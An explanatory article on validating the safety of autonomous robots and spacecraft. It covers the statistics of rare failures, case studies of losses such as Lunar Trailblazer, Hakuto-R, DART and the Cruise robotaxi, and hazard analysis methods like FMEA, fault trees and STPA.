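# Safety validation of robotic and spacecraft autonomy under rare failure conditions

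## Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Safety validation is the work of finding out how a machine that chooses its own actions can fail, and how often it will. Such machines include planetary rovers, landers, satellites, drones and robot arms. A few hundred trials are usually enough for common faults, but a test campaign of ordinary size will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs, or once in a million.

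Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a human command for each one. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines it as achieving goals while operating independently of external control. NASA distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may or may not use. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Chien, Fesq and colleagues, 2020) applies the same definition to space observatories.

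Four kinds of decision matter here. Planning selects goals and orders activities within limits such as power and fuel. Guidance computes a path or trajectory. Control turns that path into commands for motors and thrusters, and fault response restores the best working configuration after something breaks. A spacecraft landing on another planet does all of this within minutes. It chooses a landing spot clear of boulders, plots a descent, fires its engines to follow that path, and switches to a backup sensor if the radar readings stop making sense. A warehouse arm chooses the next item, plans a motion that clears the shelf, adjusts its grip as it lifts, and stops if a joint jams.

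People cannot rescue a failing robot or spacecraft in time. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. A Mars landing lasts about seven minutes, so a correction from Earth would nearly always arrive after the lander was down. Operators can also lose contact, as they did with NASA's Lunar Trailblazer orbiter a day after its launch in 2025. On Earth, people react too slowly. Real-time control programs commonly run 10 to 100 cycles per second, according to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), so a person who needs a quarter of a second to react is up to 25 cycles late.

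### The terms of a test

The system under test is the controller or vehicle software that engineers are testing for safety. A disturbance is anything variable that the system doesn't control, such as sensor noise, a gust, a stuck valve, or another vehicle's motion. A disturbance model is a probability distribution over disturbances. A failure is a run in which the system violates a stated safety requirement.

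Tests of autonomy generally need to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change the real or simulated world that it senses next. Playing recorded camera images through a rover's software is not a closed-loop test, because the images stay the same whatever the rover decides to do. In a closed loop, a small steering error slightly changes the rover's next view, which can lead to a worse decision a moment later. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a failure is therefore a trajectory over time, and that the number of possible trajectories becomes enormous. Ten possible disturbances at each of 100 time steps give 10¹⁰⁰ sequences.

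Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as checking a product against its written requirements, and validation as checking that it does its job in its intended environment. NASA's *Product Validation* summarizes this by saying that verification proves "the product was done right" and validation proves "the right product was done." For example, a rover might stop for every rock above 20 centimetres, as its requirements demand, but then bog down in loose sand, which no requirement covers. It would pass verification, but validation is supposed to catch the problem.

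### What a clean record is worth

One failing run is enough to refute a safety requirement. Passing runs can only limit how often failures happen, and the limit is easy to work out. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each run. The chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. Now find the value of p at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

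After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. For 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true probability were higher, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of that size would have no failures.

A robot arm that handles 1,000 test items without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, an arm handling 10,000 items a day would fail 30 times daily. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite 10⁻⁴ failures per item as a threshold for deploying manipulation robots at scale. Supporting that rate with the same confidence takes 30,000 items without a failure. An arm that fails on average once in 10,000 items will pass a 1,000-item test without a failure about nine times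 in ten.

Random testing is also inefficient. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, explains that failures tend to occur in unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings, so ordinary testing can use most of its budget on runs without a failure. In one of its case studies, where one car followed another, a simplified model had identified a set of safe starting conditions. Under a more realistic model, the failures were in a small region near the edge of that set.

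Often engineers want an estimate of p as well as a ceiling on it. The plain way to get one is Monte Carlo simulation: draw disturbances at random from the disturbance model, simulate N runs, and divide the number of failures by N. The standard error of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/N). Divide by p, and for small p the relative error e is about 1/√(pN), which gives

N ≈ 1/(p e²)

For a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁵ and a relative error of 10%, the required number of runs, N, is 10 million. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Those runs would produce about 100 failures, and the precision of the estimate depends on that number. The 10% is one standard error, so about one estimate in three will be off by more than that. Getting within 10% at 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many runs.

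| True failure probability per run | Clean runs needed to support it at 95% | Runs to estimate it within 10% | Time for that estimate on one computer, at a minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 100,000 | 69 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 million | 1.9 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 million | 19 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion | 190,000 years |

A thousand computers would cut the 19 years to a week, so testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ is feasible with a fast simulator. Testing for 10⁻⁹ would still take 190 years on the same computers. Adding computers does not speed up physical tests.

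### Butler and Finelli on flight software

The last row of the table is where civil aviation sits, with a customary target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked whether anyone could show by testing that software reaches such levels. Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the beginning, and the randomness comes from the inputs that the outside world feeds it. If each input triggers a fault with constant probability p, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of failure within t hours is

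P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

If the required probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy on test would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but a single observed failure would give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

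Engineers repair bugs as they find them during testing, and perhaps they can extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.00077 with six removed. On the fitted trend, that program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but encountering the 23rd bug would alone take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, encountering the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

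Redundancy looks more promising because it works for hardware, but its benefit for software depends on whether separately written versions fail independently. In one scheme, three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote, so the system goes wrong only when at least two versions err on the same input. If each version fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per execution, and the failures are independent, the probability of a double failure is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

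Hardware parts with separate housings and power supplies have physical reasons to fail independently. Software bugs come from human reasoning, so two teams can make the same mistake. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Testing also cannot show whether versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took that as proof of independence would estimate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

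Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but many robots have looser targets. The 30,000 failure-free picks needed for a warehouse arm take 50 hours at ten picks a minute. Testing also takes less time, at least in theory, when a system makes decisions infrequently. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3. A spacecraft's daily activity planner is closer to that case than its landing controller is. But systems that decide infrequently usually need more computing per decision, and somebody still has to judge whether each answer was right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but grants that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood,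 in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". These three positions are compatible, because testing can support modest reliability claims but becomes infeasible well before failure rates reach 10⁻⁹.

### Kalra and Paddock on road miles

The best-known version of this calculation is for self-driving cars, because human drivers provide a benchmark. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show a death rate no higher than that. With no deaths at all, they would need 275 million miles for 95% confidence, which is the 3/N rule solved for N, or 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour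 would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

No real fleet of self-driving cars will have a perfect record, and measuring its death rate takes far more driving than a test that assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which the cars would be involved in about 96 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known in 2016, would need 400 years to drive that far. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to cover the same total distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. A fleet could demonstrate the human rate of reported crashes with 1.6 million crash-free miles.

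Ordinary testing is even less likely to reveal rare failures in spacecraft than in cars. Many spacecraft are one of a kind, so test hours can't be spread across a fleet, and nobody can rehearse the actual landing.

### Independence and an unchanged system

Both calculations multiply the same probability repeatedly, which is valid only if the runs are independent and the system stays the same throughout. It is easy to break independence by reusing test conditions. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 landings but draws only 100 wind histories and uses each one ten times. If failure depends only on the wind, N is 100, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. The conditions must also match those of real use. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out that the miles in the RAND figures count only if the cars meet the same range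 and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with.

Test results count as statistical evidence only while the system stays unchanged, and this requirement is hard to meet. A repair that removes one fault may add another, so strictly speaking, testing must start over after every software update. To keep using the earlier evidence, engineers need a separate argument that the change could not have affected safety. Kalra and Paddock note that as autonomous cars improve, it will take many millions of miles to confirm each change statistically. A controller that keeps learning in service changes too often to build up a test record at all.

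### What simulation can be asked to do

Failures at these rates are too rare to wait for, so engineers search for them in simulation. Corso and colleagues divide this work into three tasks. Here x is a whole sequence of disturbances, p(x) is its likelihood under the disturbance model, f(x) is the resulting run, and ψ is the safety requirement.

- Falsification searches for any x such that f(x) violates ψ. For a lander, that could be any pattern of gusts that tips it over.
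- Most-likely failure analysis searches for the x with the highest p(x) among all those that end in failure. A freak gust may topple any lander; a tip-over in ordinary wind combined with a slightly noisy altimeter is more urgent to fix.
- Failure probability estimation computes P_fail = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}], the expected share of failing runs when x follows the disturbance model.

Falsification gives designers failures to repair, but if a search finds none, they still don't know how safe the system is. Stanford AI Lab researchers list as an open question how confident anyone can be in a system when no search has found a failure. Certification requires an estimate of the probability of failure. Plain Monte Carlo can provide one with the amount of simulation shown in the table above. Importance sampling can reduce that amount by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and weighting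 the results to correct for this. Errors in the simulator and the disturbance model carry over into all of these results, and He and colleagues warn that the estimate may understate the real risk.

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers two other approaches besides sampling. Formal proof uses a mathematical model of the system to show that no allowed disturbance can lead to failure, but it becomes difficult as systems grow. Runtime monitoring tracks the machine while it operates so that a simpler, trusted program can intervene before an unsafe action takes effect.

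## How spacecraft and robots have failed

Rarity explains only some of the accidents on record. In several of the best-documented losses, the failure was almost certain from the moment the machine began its real mission, and nobody had run the test that would have revealed it. Other failures needed a coincidence of timing that thousands of test runs could miss. It helps to split the probability in two:

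P(failure) = P(trigger) × P(failure | trigger)

The trigger is the situation that exposes a fault. If a solar panel's software has a reversed sign, any command to turn the panel is a trigger, and both factors are close to 1. If two programs conflict only when they act in the same microsecond, the trigger is very unlikely.

### Lunar Trailblazer

Lunar Trailblazer was a small NASA orbiter meant to map water on the Moon. Caltech led the mission, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed it, and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft. It launched on 26 February 2025, and controllers lost contact the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) sets out the causes. Its findings became public in February 2026, after the broadcaster NPR filed a freedom of information request. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* puts the cost of the mission at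 $72 million.

Each solar panel turned on a motorised joint called a gimbal. The interface document defined a positive angle as clockwise, and a motor test confirmed that the hardware turned that way. But the engineers who wrote the panel commands had defined the axis in the opposite direction, so they took positive to mean counter-clockwise. They calculated the target angles accordingly and hard-coded them in the software. Reversing the sign of an angle θ puts a panel 2θ away from its proper position, so a panel that turns 90 degrees the wrong way ends up 180 degrees off. According to NPR, the panels pointed 180 degrees away from the Sun.

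During the motor test, someone noted that the two panels rotated in opposite directions, but the team closed the note on the grounds that the software allowed for it. An end-to-end "phasing" test, in which engineers command the panels with the final flight software and check which way they face, would have shown whether it did. The project had listed this test as mandatory. However, Lockheed Martin tested without the final software and flight commands, and the project did not notice that this fell short of the requirement or record the gap on a risk list. Shortly before shipping, engineers loaded a new configuration for safe mode, the minimal state in which a spacecraft points its panels at the Sun and waits for commands from the ground. By then the panels could no longer move, so the rehearsal that followed could not reveal the error.

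The pointing error was one of several faults that made each other worse after launch:

1. The fault protection software detected a dangerously high voltage and responded. The voltage was normal, but the alarm limit was too low. A power specialist had corrected the number before launch, but the correction never reached the flight software.
2. The spacecraft's power supply and main computer reset, and safe mode turned the panels away from the Sun.
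3. Controllers discovered the pointing error and corrected it, but not in permanent memory. Every later reset restored the wrong setting.
4. The false voltage alarm went off three more times. A bug in its response left the safe-mode commands running, the two sets of commands collided, and the computer rebooted again.
5. Another power reset switched off the radio, which came back on in the wrong configuration. For four hours, controllers could detect its signal but could not send the corrections they had prepared.
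6. After a third restart the radio came up correctly, but the battery was almost empty. The spacecraft lost power within five minutes.

The panel concluded that any one of these anomalies "could have been recoverable given enough time", but that the combination was too much. Controllers had already found the pointing error and turned the panels back, which supports this conclusion for that fault. The faults were also far from independent. False alarms led to resets, resets undid the pointing correction, and the wrong pointing drained the battery that controllers needed for another attempt. Multiplying the faults' separate probabilities would therefore have badly underestimated the chance of losing the spacecraft.

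Fault protection is supposed to break such a chain, but here it caused much of the damage. Lockheed Martin had taken a design meant for spacecraft with backup hardware and adapted it for a spacecraft that had none. Two parts of the system could order safe mode, and engineers had not examined what would happen when several command sequences ran at once. NASA also found that the power supply had reset itself during ground testing. The team added an automatic response to the resets without finding their cause, and the resets recurred in flight.

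The mission also had no formal team for handling anomalies, and some ground staff worked shifts of more than 24 hours. The panel thought that a power specialist who checked the battery readings before contact was lost would have seen a serious problem. Rehearsals had not prepared the controllers for cascading faults.

### The dispute over class D missions

Lunar Trailblazer was a class D mission, NASA's category for cheaper projects on which it accepts more risk. Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, told NPR that the accepted risk was supposed to be less precise science, not the loss of the whole mission. He says that "cheap failure is no good for anybody," but he accepts risks that a team has understood and reduced.

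Lockheed Martin replied in a statement that it was improving its fault management, flight software and pre-launch testing, but that it had to balance this against the risk accepted in programmes that have less money and management and "move faster by design". NASA's science chief, Nicky Fox, defended such projects in NASA JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* as "high-risk, high-reward missions" that reduce the risk for later small satellites.

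The panel's findings partly support Lockheed Martin. The budget paid for enough staff to deal with "known fires" but not to look for unknown problems. The chief engineer's post was vacant for two years, and a change of launch vehicle brought the launch date forward by about a year. The panel asked whether NASA's cost cap for such missions was too low.

For this loss, though, Hubbard has the stronger argument. A team can accept only the risks it knows about, and nobody had identified the missing phasing test as a risk. Lockheed Martin also finished assembly and testing with reserves that nobody asked to spend, then paused for about six weeks before launch to save on labour. Its managers knew of 11 test failures whose causes remained unverified, considered them risky, and accepted them because the mission was class D. Cheap missions may still be worthwhile overall, because a programme could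 lose several and still return more science per dollar than a single expensive spacecraft.

NASA gave another class D mission, the twin Mars probes called Escapade, extra scrutiny before their launch in November 2025. They too were silent at first, for six hours, but this was because the antennas on the ground were pointed slightly off target.

### Sensor readings that misled the software

A machine can also fail with every component working. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. The lander estimated its altitude from its own motion and checked the estimate against a radar. As it crossed the rim of a crater, the ground dropped away by about 3 kilometres and the radar reading jumped. The software rejected the correct reading as a sensor fault.

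Engineers include such filters for good reason, because radars do sometimes give nonsense. A typical filter accepts a measured altitude z only if it is close enough to the current estimate ẑ:

|z − ẑ| ≤ g

Here g is the largest gap the designers consider believable. If g is less than 3 kilometres, a sudden 3-kilometre jump fails the check. The estimate then goes uncorrected, so the next true readings fail too. According to ispace, the lander's estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander continued a slow, controlled descent until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. Under lunar gravity, a fall from 5 kilometres ends at about 127 metres per second.

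The company had simulated many landings, but it changed the landing site after its main design review in 2021, and the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new approach. One simulated descent over the real crater rim, with the flight filter running, would probably have exposed the problem.

NASA's 2005 DART spacecraft (a later NASA mission with the same name deliberately struck an asteroid) had nearly the opposite problem, because its software relied on a wrong reading. It was supposed to approach a satellite and manoeuvre around it without human help. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a series of faults led it to collide with the satellite instead.

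NASA's mishap investigators traced those faults to navigation. When DART's estimated position differed too much from the measured one, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the measurements. These included a velocity from a satellite-navigation receiver that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. That error shifts a position estimate by 36 metres a minute, so the gap soon reopened and the software reset again. The repeated corrections used up fuel. DART also narrowly missed a waypoint that would have switched its close-range sensor to full tracking. It hit its target at about 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation data showed it 130 metres away and retreating. The collision-avoidance function used the same bad data, so it did not prevent the collision.

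The receiver's error was present throughout the flight. Testing had missed it because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. A hardware-in-the-loop test, which would have connected the real receiver to the navigation software, would have had a good chance of revealing the resets on the ground.

### Timing faults on Deep Space 1 and BepiColombo

NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in 1998, was arguably the first spacecraft to use artificial intelligence, according to Hobbs and colleagues. An experimental program called Remote Agent controlled it without human supervision for a combined 24 hours in May 1999. On the second day, Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine as planned. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition known as deadlock.

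The cause was a short gap between two steps in the code. A task would check whether anything new had happened and, if not, go to sleep until a signal woke it. If the signal arrived after the check but before the task was asleep, the task missed it and stayed asleep. If, for example, the gap lasts ten microseconds and one signal arrives at a random moment each second, each signal has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting the gap. That chance changes with the speed of the computer and what else is running. The fault had not appeared in extensive ground testing.

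More runs of the same kind would have been a poor way to find the fault. In 1997, researchers at NASA Ames had used a model checker, a program that checks the possible orderings of events, on another part of Remote Agent. They found five errors in how its tasks interacted, and one closely resembled the fault that later stopped Remote Agent in flight. Nobody had applied the method to the code that deadlocked. Controllers regained command of the spacecraft, and the experiment later met its goals.

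*BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”* (Parsonson, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the joint European and Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo turned away from Earth, as planned, and fired four thrusters about 635 kilometres above Mercury. The burn should have lasted 37 minutes, but when contact resumed, the spacecraft was in safe mode and the burn had ended early. The European Space Agency's *Latest updates* (2026) attributes this to a software glitch, which left the spacecraft in a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one.

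CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey* adds that the fault involved attitude guidance and thruster control, and that the spacecraft completed about 77% of the manoeuvre. HeadTopics' *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch* gives the most detailed explanation, but it is an AI-assisted summary of other reports, so its details are less reliable. According to the summary, a timing mismatch between the guidance software and the thruster controls produced an abnormally strong command and interrupted the burn after 28 minutes. ESA reportedly calculated afterwards that the chance of this was one in six.

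A one-in-six failure is easy to find if the simulator reproduces the timing. The chance of missing it in n independent runs is (5/6)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 17 runs. In-flight testing was much less likely to reveal it. The spacecraft had fired the same thrusters for 8 minutes and 42 seconds in September without trouble, but if the risk builds up evenly over a burn, a test of that length had only about a 4% chance of showing the fault. HeadTopics also reports that the problem had been simulated but that the team did not use it in training for the arrival, which would make follow-up on the simulations the weak point.

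Stopping and waiting in safe mode is usually harmless during a long cruise between planets, but a spacecraft that stops braking too soon during an orbit insertion flies past its destination. BepiColombo had slowed down enough to be captured, and Ignacio Tanco, who runs the mission's flight operations, said the team had been "rather lucky".

Fixing the software was also risky. Crónica's *BepiColombo afronta una fase clave en su misión de exploración de Mercurio* (2026) explains that a patch would have needed several rounds of verification and validation and a restart of the onboard computer, and there was no time before the mission's two orbiters were due to separate on 9 December. Controllers chose to command the remaining burns differently instead. They could not wait, because long eclipses begin on 20 December. Flight controllers told the German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Merkur-Sonde*,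 that the battery could in theory run out if the orbit were still too high by then, though they were far from that point. In early December the separation was still on schedule, according to ESA's *BepiColombo orbiters to separate on 9–10 December* (2026).

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles per hour.

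A safety feature caused the second movement. After a minor collision, the software was designed to pull the car out of traffic so that it would not cause another one. It did so here because it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was no longer tracking the woman, who was underneath the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after such a crash.

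In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one. But an engineer who asked what the car should do with a person underneath it could have tested this in an afternoon, using a dummy on a test track.

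### Which failures were rare

| Case | Mechanism | How likely the failure was | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Trailblazer, panel pointing | Omitted test | Certain whenever safe mode turned the panels | Moving the panels with the final flight software |
| Lunar Trailblazer, loss of the mission | Several survivable faults at once; protective responses that did harm | High, given the faults already on board | Triggering several fault responses together |
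| Hakuto-R | True reading rejected as false | Nearly certain on the chosen route | Simulated descent over the real terrain |
| DART | False reading accepted; resets that did harm | High, because the receiver error was constant | Navigation test with the real receiver |
| Deep Space 1 | Timing interaction | Rare | Systematic check of event orderings |
| BepiColombo | Timing interaction | Reportedly one in six | About 17 full-length burns with realistic timing |
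| Cruise | Protective response that did harm | Rare trigger, predictable response | Staged collision with a dummy under the car |

Where failure was nearly certain, more simulated runs would not have helped unless the simulation was also corrected. If a simulator used the same wrong axis definition as Lunar Trailblazer's flight commands, 10,000 simulated missions would all pass. The 3/N rule would then give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure probability, when the true figure for the panel pointing is 100%. The DART team made this kind of mistake when it simulated a perfect receiver. The remedy is to check the software against something that does not share its assumptions, such as the real hardware, a map of the real terrain, or an engineer's independent calculation of which way the panels should face.

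Deep Space 1 needed a different remedy because its test set-up could produce the fault but almost never did. Engineers can find such faults by steering tests towards dangerous timings or by checking every possible order of events. The remedy for the Cruise accident is hazard analysis, the systematic listing of what could go wrong, because testers can deliberately create a rare trigger once it has been listed.

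Combinations of faults are the hardest to cover. A spacecraft with 30 automatic fault responses has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples, even without counting differences in order or timing. A team can simulate all the pairs but has to choose among larger combinations. The best candidates are combinations of responses that share a resource. On Lunar Trailblazer, the false voltage alarm, the panel commands and the radio all depended on the same power supply.

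## Hazard analysis and models of what can go wrong

Before running a simulation, engineers must decide which faults and conditions to include. Hazard analysis lists them, and a disturbance model assigns probabilities to them. A fault missing from the model will never occur in a simulated run.

Suppose a small cargo craft is docking with a space station. A laser sensor measures the distance, software fires the thrusters, and an astronaut watching a display can command an abort, which makes the craft back away. Engineers have three main methods for listing what could go wrong.

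### From the parts upward

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts one at a time, list the ways each can fail, and work out what would follow. They often score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. On scales of 1 to 5, part of the table might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
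|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster valve | Sticks open | Craft speeds towards the station | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Laser sensor | Repeats its last reading | Software brakes too late | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Camera | Picture flickers | Crew postpones docking | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |

Multiplying the scores in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a crude way to rank failures. A flickering picture can score twice as high as a valve failure that could wreck the station, so a team that ranks by the product alone may work on the wrong problem. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it handles combinations of failures poorly.

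### From the accident downward

An analyst builds a fault tree by working backward from an accident. The accident goes at the top, its immediate causes go underneath, and the analyst keeps splitting causes until they are simple enough to assign probabilities to. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. The smallest sets of events that produce the accident are called minimal cut sets.

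For the docking craft, a collision requires a dangerous approach and a failed abort. Say the valve sticks open in 1 docking in 10,000, the sensor freezes in 9 in 10,000, and the abort fails 1 time in 100. For rare events, the probabilities under an OR gate simply add, and independent events under an AND gate multiply:

P(collision) ≈ (0.0001 + 0.0009) × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

The two minimal cut sets are valve plus abort and sensor plus abort. The second accounts for 90% of the risk, so a better sensor would reduce risk far more than a better valve.

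FMEA tables and fault trees need revising whenever the design changes. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes generating both from a design model for HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine spacecraft.

### Unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. They go through every command and ask how it could be dangerous. For the abort command, the answers might be:

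- Missing: the craft is closing too fast and nobody commands an abort.
- Wrong: someone commands an abort after the latches have closed, and the thrusters pull on the station.
- Badly timed: the command arrives when the craft is too close to stop.
- Cut short: the thrusters stop firing before the craft has reversed.

Finally, the analysts look for causes. The astronaut might not abort because the display gets its distance reading from the same laser sensor as the guidance software. If the sensor freezes, the display will look normal and the astronaut will have no reason to intervene. A frozen sensor alone would then be enough to cause a collision, and the fault tree should have given a probability of about 9 in 10,000, which is 90 times higher than its original result.

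*Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues) applies the method to Japan's H-II Transfer Vehicle (HTV), a cargo craft. The HTV stopped 10 metres below the International Space Station, where the crew switched off its thrusters and caught it with a robotic arm. If the thrusters had stayed on, the craft could have treated contact with the arm as a disturbance and tried to correct its position. But the HTV drifted once they were off, so the crew had to catch it within 99 seconds or switch the thrusters back on.

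The team found eight kinds of hazardous command and traced the causes of one, in which the craft drifts out of reach and nobody reactivates it in time. STPA produced the same five categories of cause as the existing fault tree and nine more, including a frozen video monitor, delayed commands, and a status message that wrongly reports the thrusters as active. The team believed that the HTV's design and procedures already dealt with the extra causes but had not yet confirmed this. The comparison covered only one hazard, and the inventor of STPA took part in it.

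The Japanese space agency, JAXA, has since chosen STPA for the automated docking of HTV-X, the successor to the HTV. *Comprehensive Safety Design for Time-critical HTV-X Automated Docking Operations* (Tsujita, Kozawa et al., 2023) explains that the craft and its docking mechanism are complex and have to work together. The method also suits robots on Earth. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a medical robot whose parts can interact dangerously even when each works correctly.

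### JPL's onboard planner

JPL engineers tried STPA on MEXEC, a program that plans a spacecraft's activities on board and adjusts them to current conditions. MEXEC first flew on ASTERIA, a small satellite in Earth orbit. *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing* (Smith, Feather and Huntsberger, 2019) traces the commands from the human operator to the planner, then through the controller to the flight software. The engineers identified 26 potential interactions and checked whether each could be wrong or missing, or could start or end too early or too late.

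One row of their table covers the hazard that an operator might upload a task network that the planner could execute unsafely. Every component would be working properly, so a hardware FMEA would not list this hazard. The team's remedy was to check the network for unsafe paths before upload.

The analysis in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (Smith, Feather and colleagues, 2020) took six one-hour meetings with the satellite and planner teams over three months, plus work in between. Smith and colleagues considered this reasonable for a project of that size, but they also mention the case's manageable size as a reason the trial was plausible. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for something as complex as a helicopter operation, and it includes no way of ranking them.

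### Comparing the three methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system.

| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
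|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

After adjusting for the extra time it took, STPA still produced more requirements per minute than FMEA, but only by about 10%. The first column adds up to 100%, so its figures are shares of what the students reported and don't measure how much all three methods missed. With nine group sessions and mostly inexperienced analysts, the experiment is weak evidence about professional teams. It still supports using more than one method, since none found even half of the total.

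Language models can now draft much of a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and makes the model fill in each blank or justify leaving it out. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The paper warns that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist and write requirements too vague to test. The blanks depend on a control diagram that the model draws, so a controller missing from the diagram gets no blanks.

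Going through commands one by one can also miss combinations of failures. Michiura, of Japan Manned Space Systems, gives the example of a controller that receives motion data from two inertial units. If the controller can work with either unit alone, an analyst may mark the loss of each as harmless and never consider the loss of both.

### Putting probabilities on the list

Engineers get the numbers for a disturbance model from flight data, component reliability figures or expert judgement. Flight data are the most direct source, but they provide little information about extremes. Suppose the sideways error at docking has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the latches miss if it exceeds 10 centimetres. Under a normal distribution, that happens about 6 times in 10 million. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation but fatter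 tails, it happens about 3 times in 1,000, more than 5,000 times as often. Engineers could hardly tell from a dozen past dockings which distribution is right.

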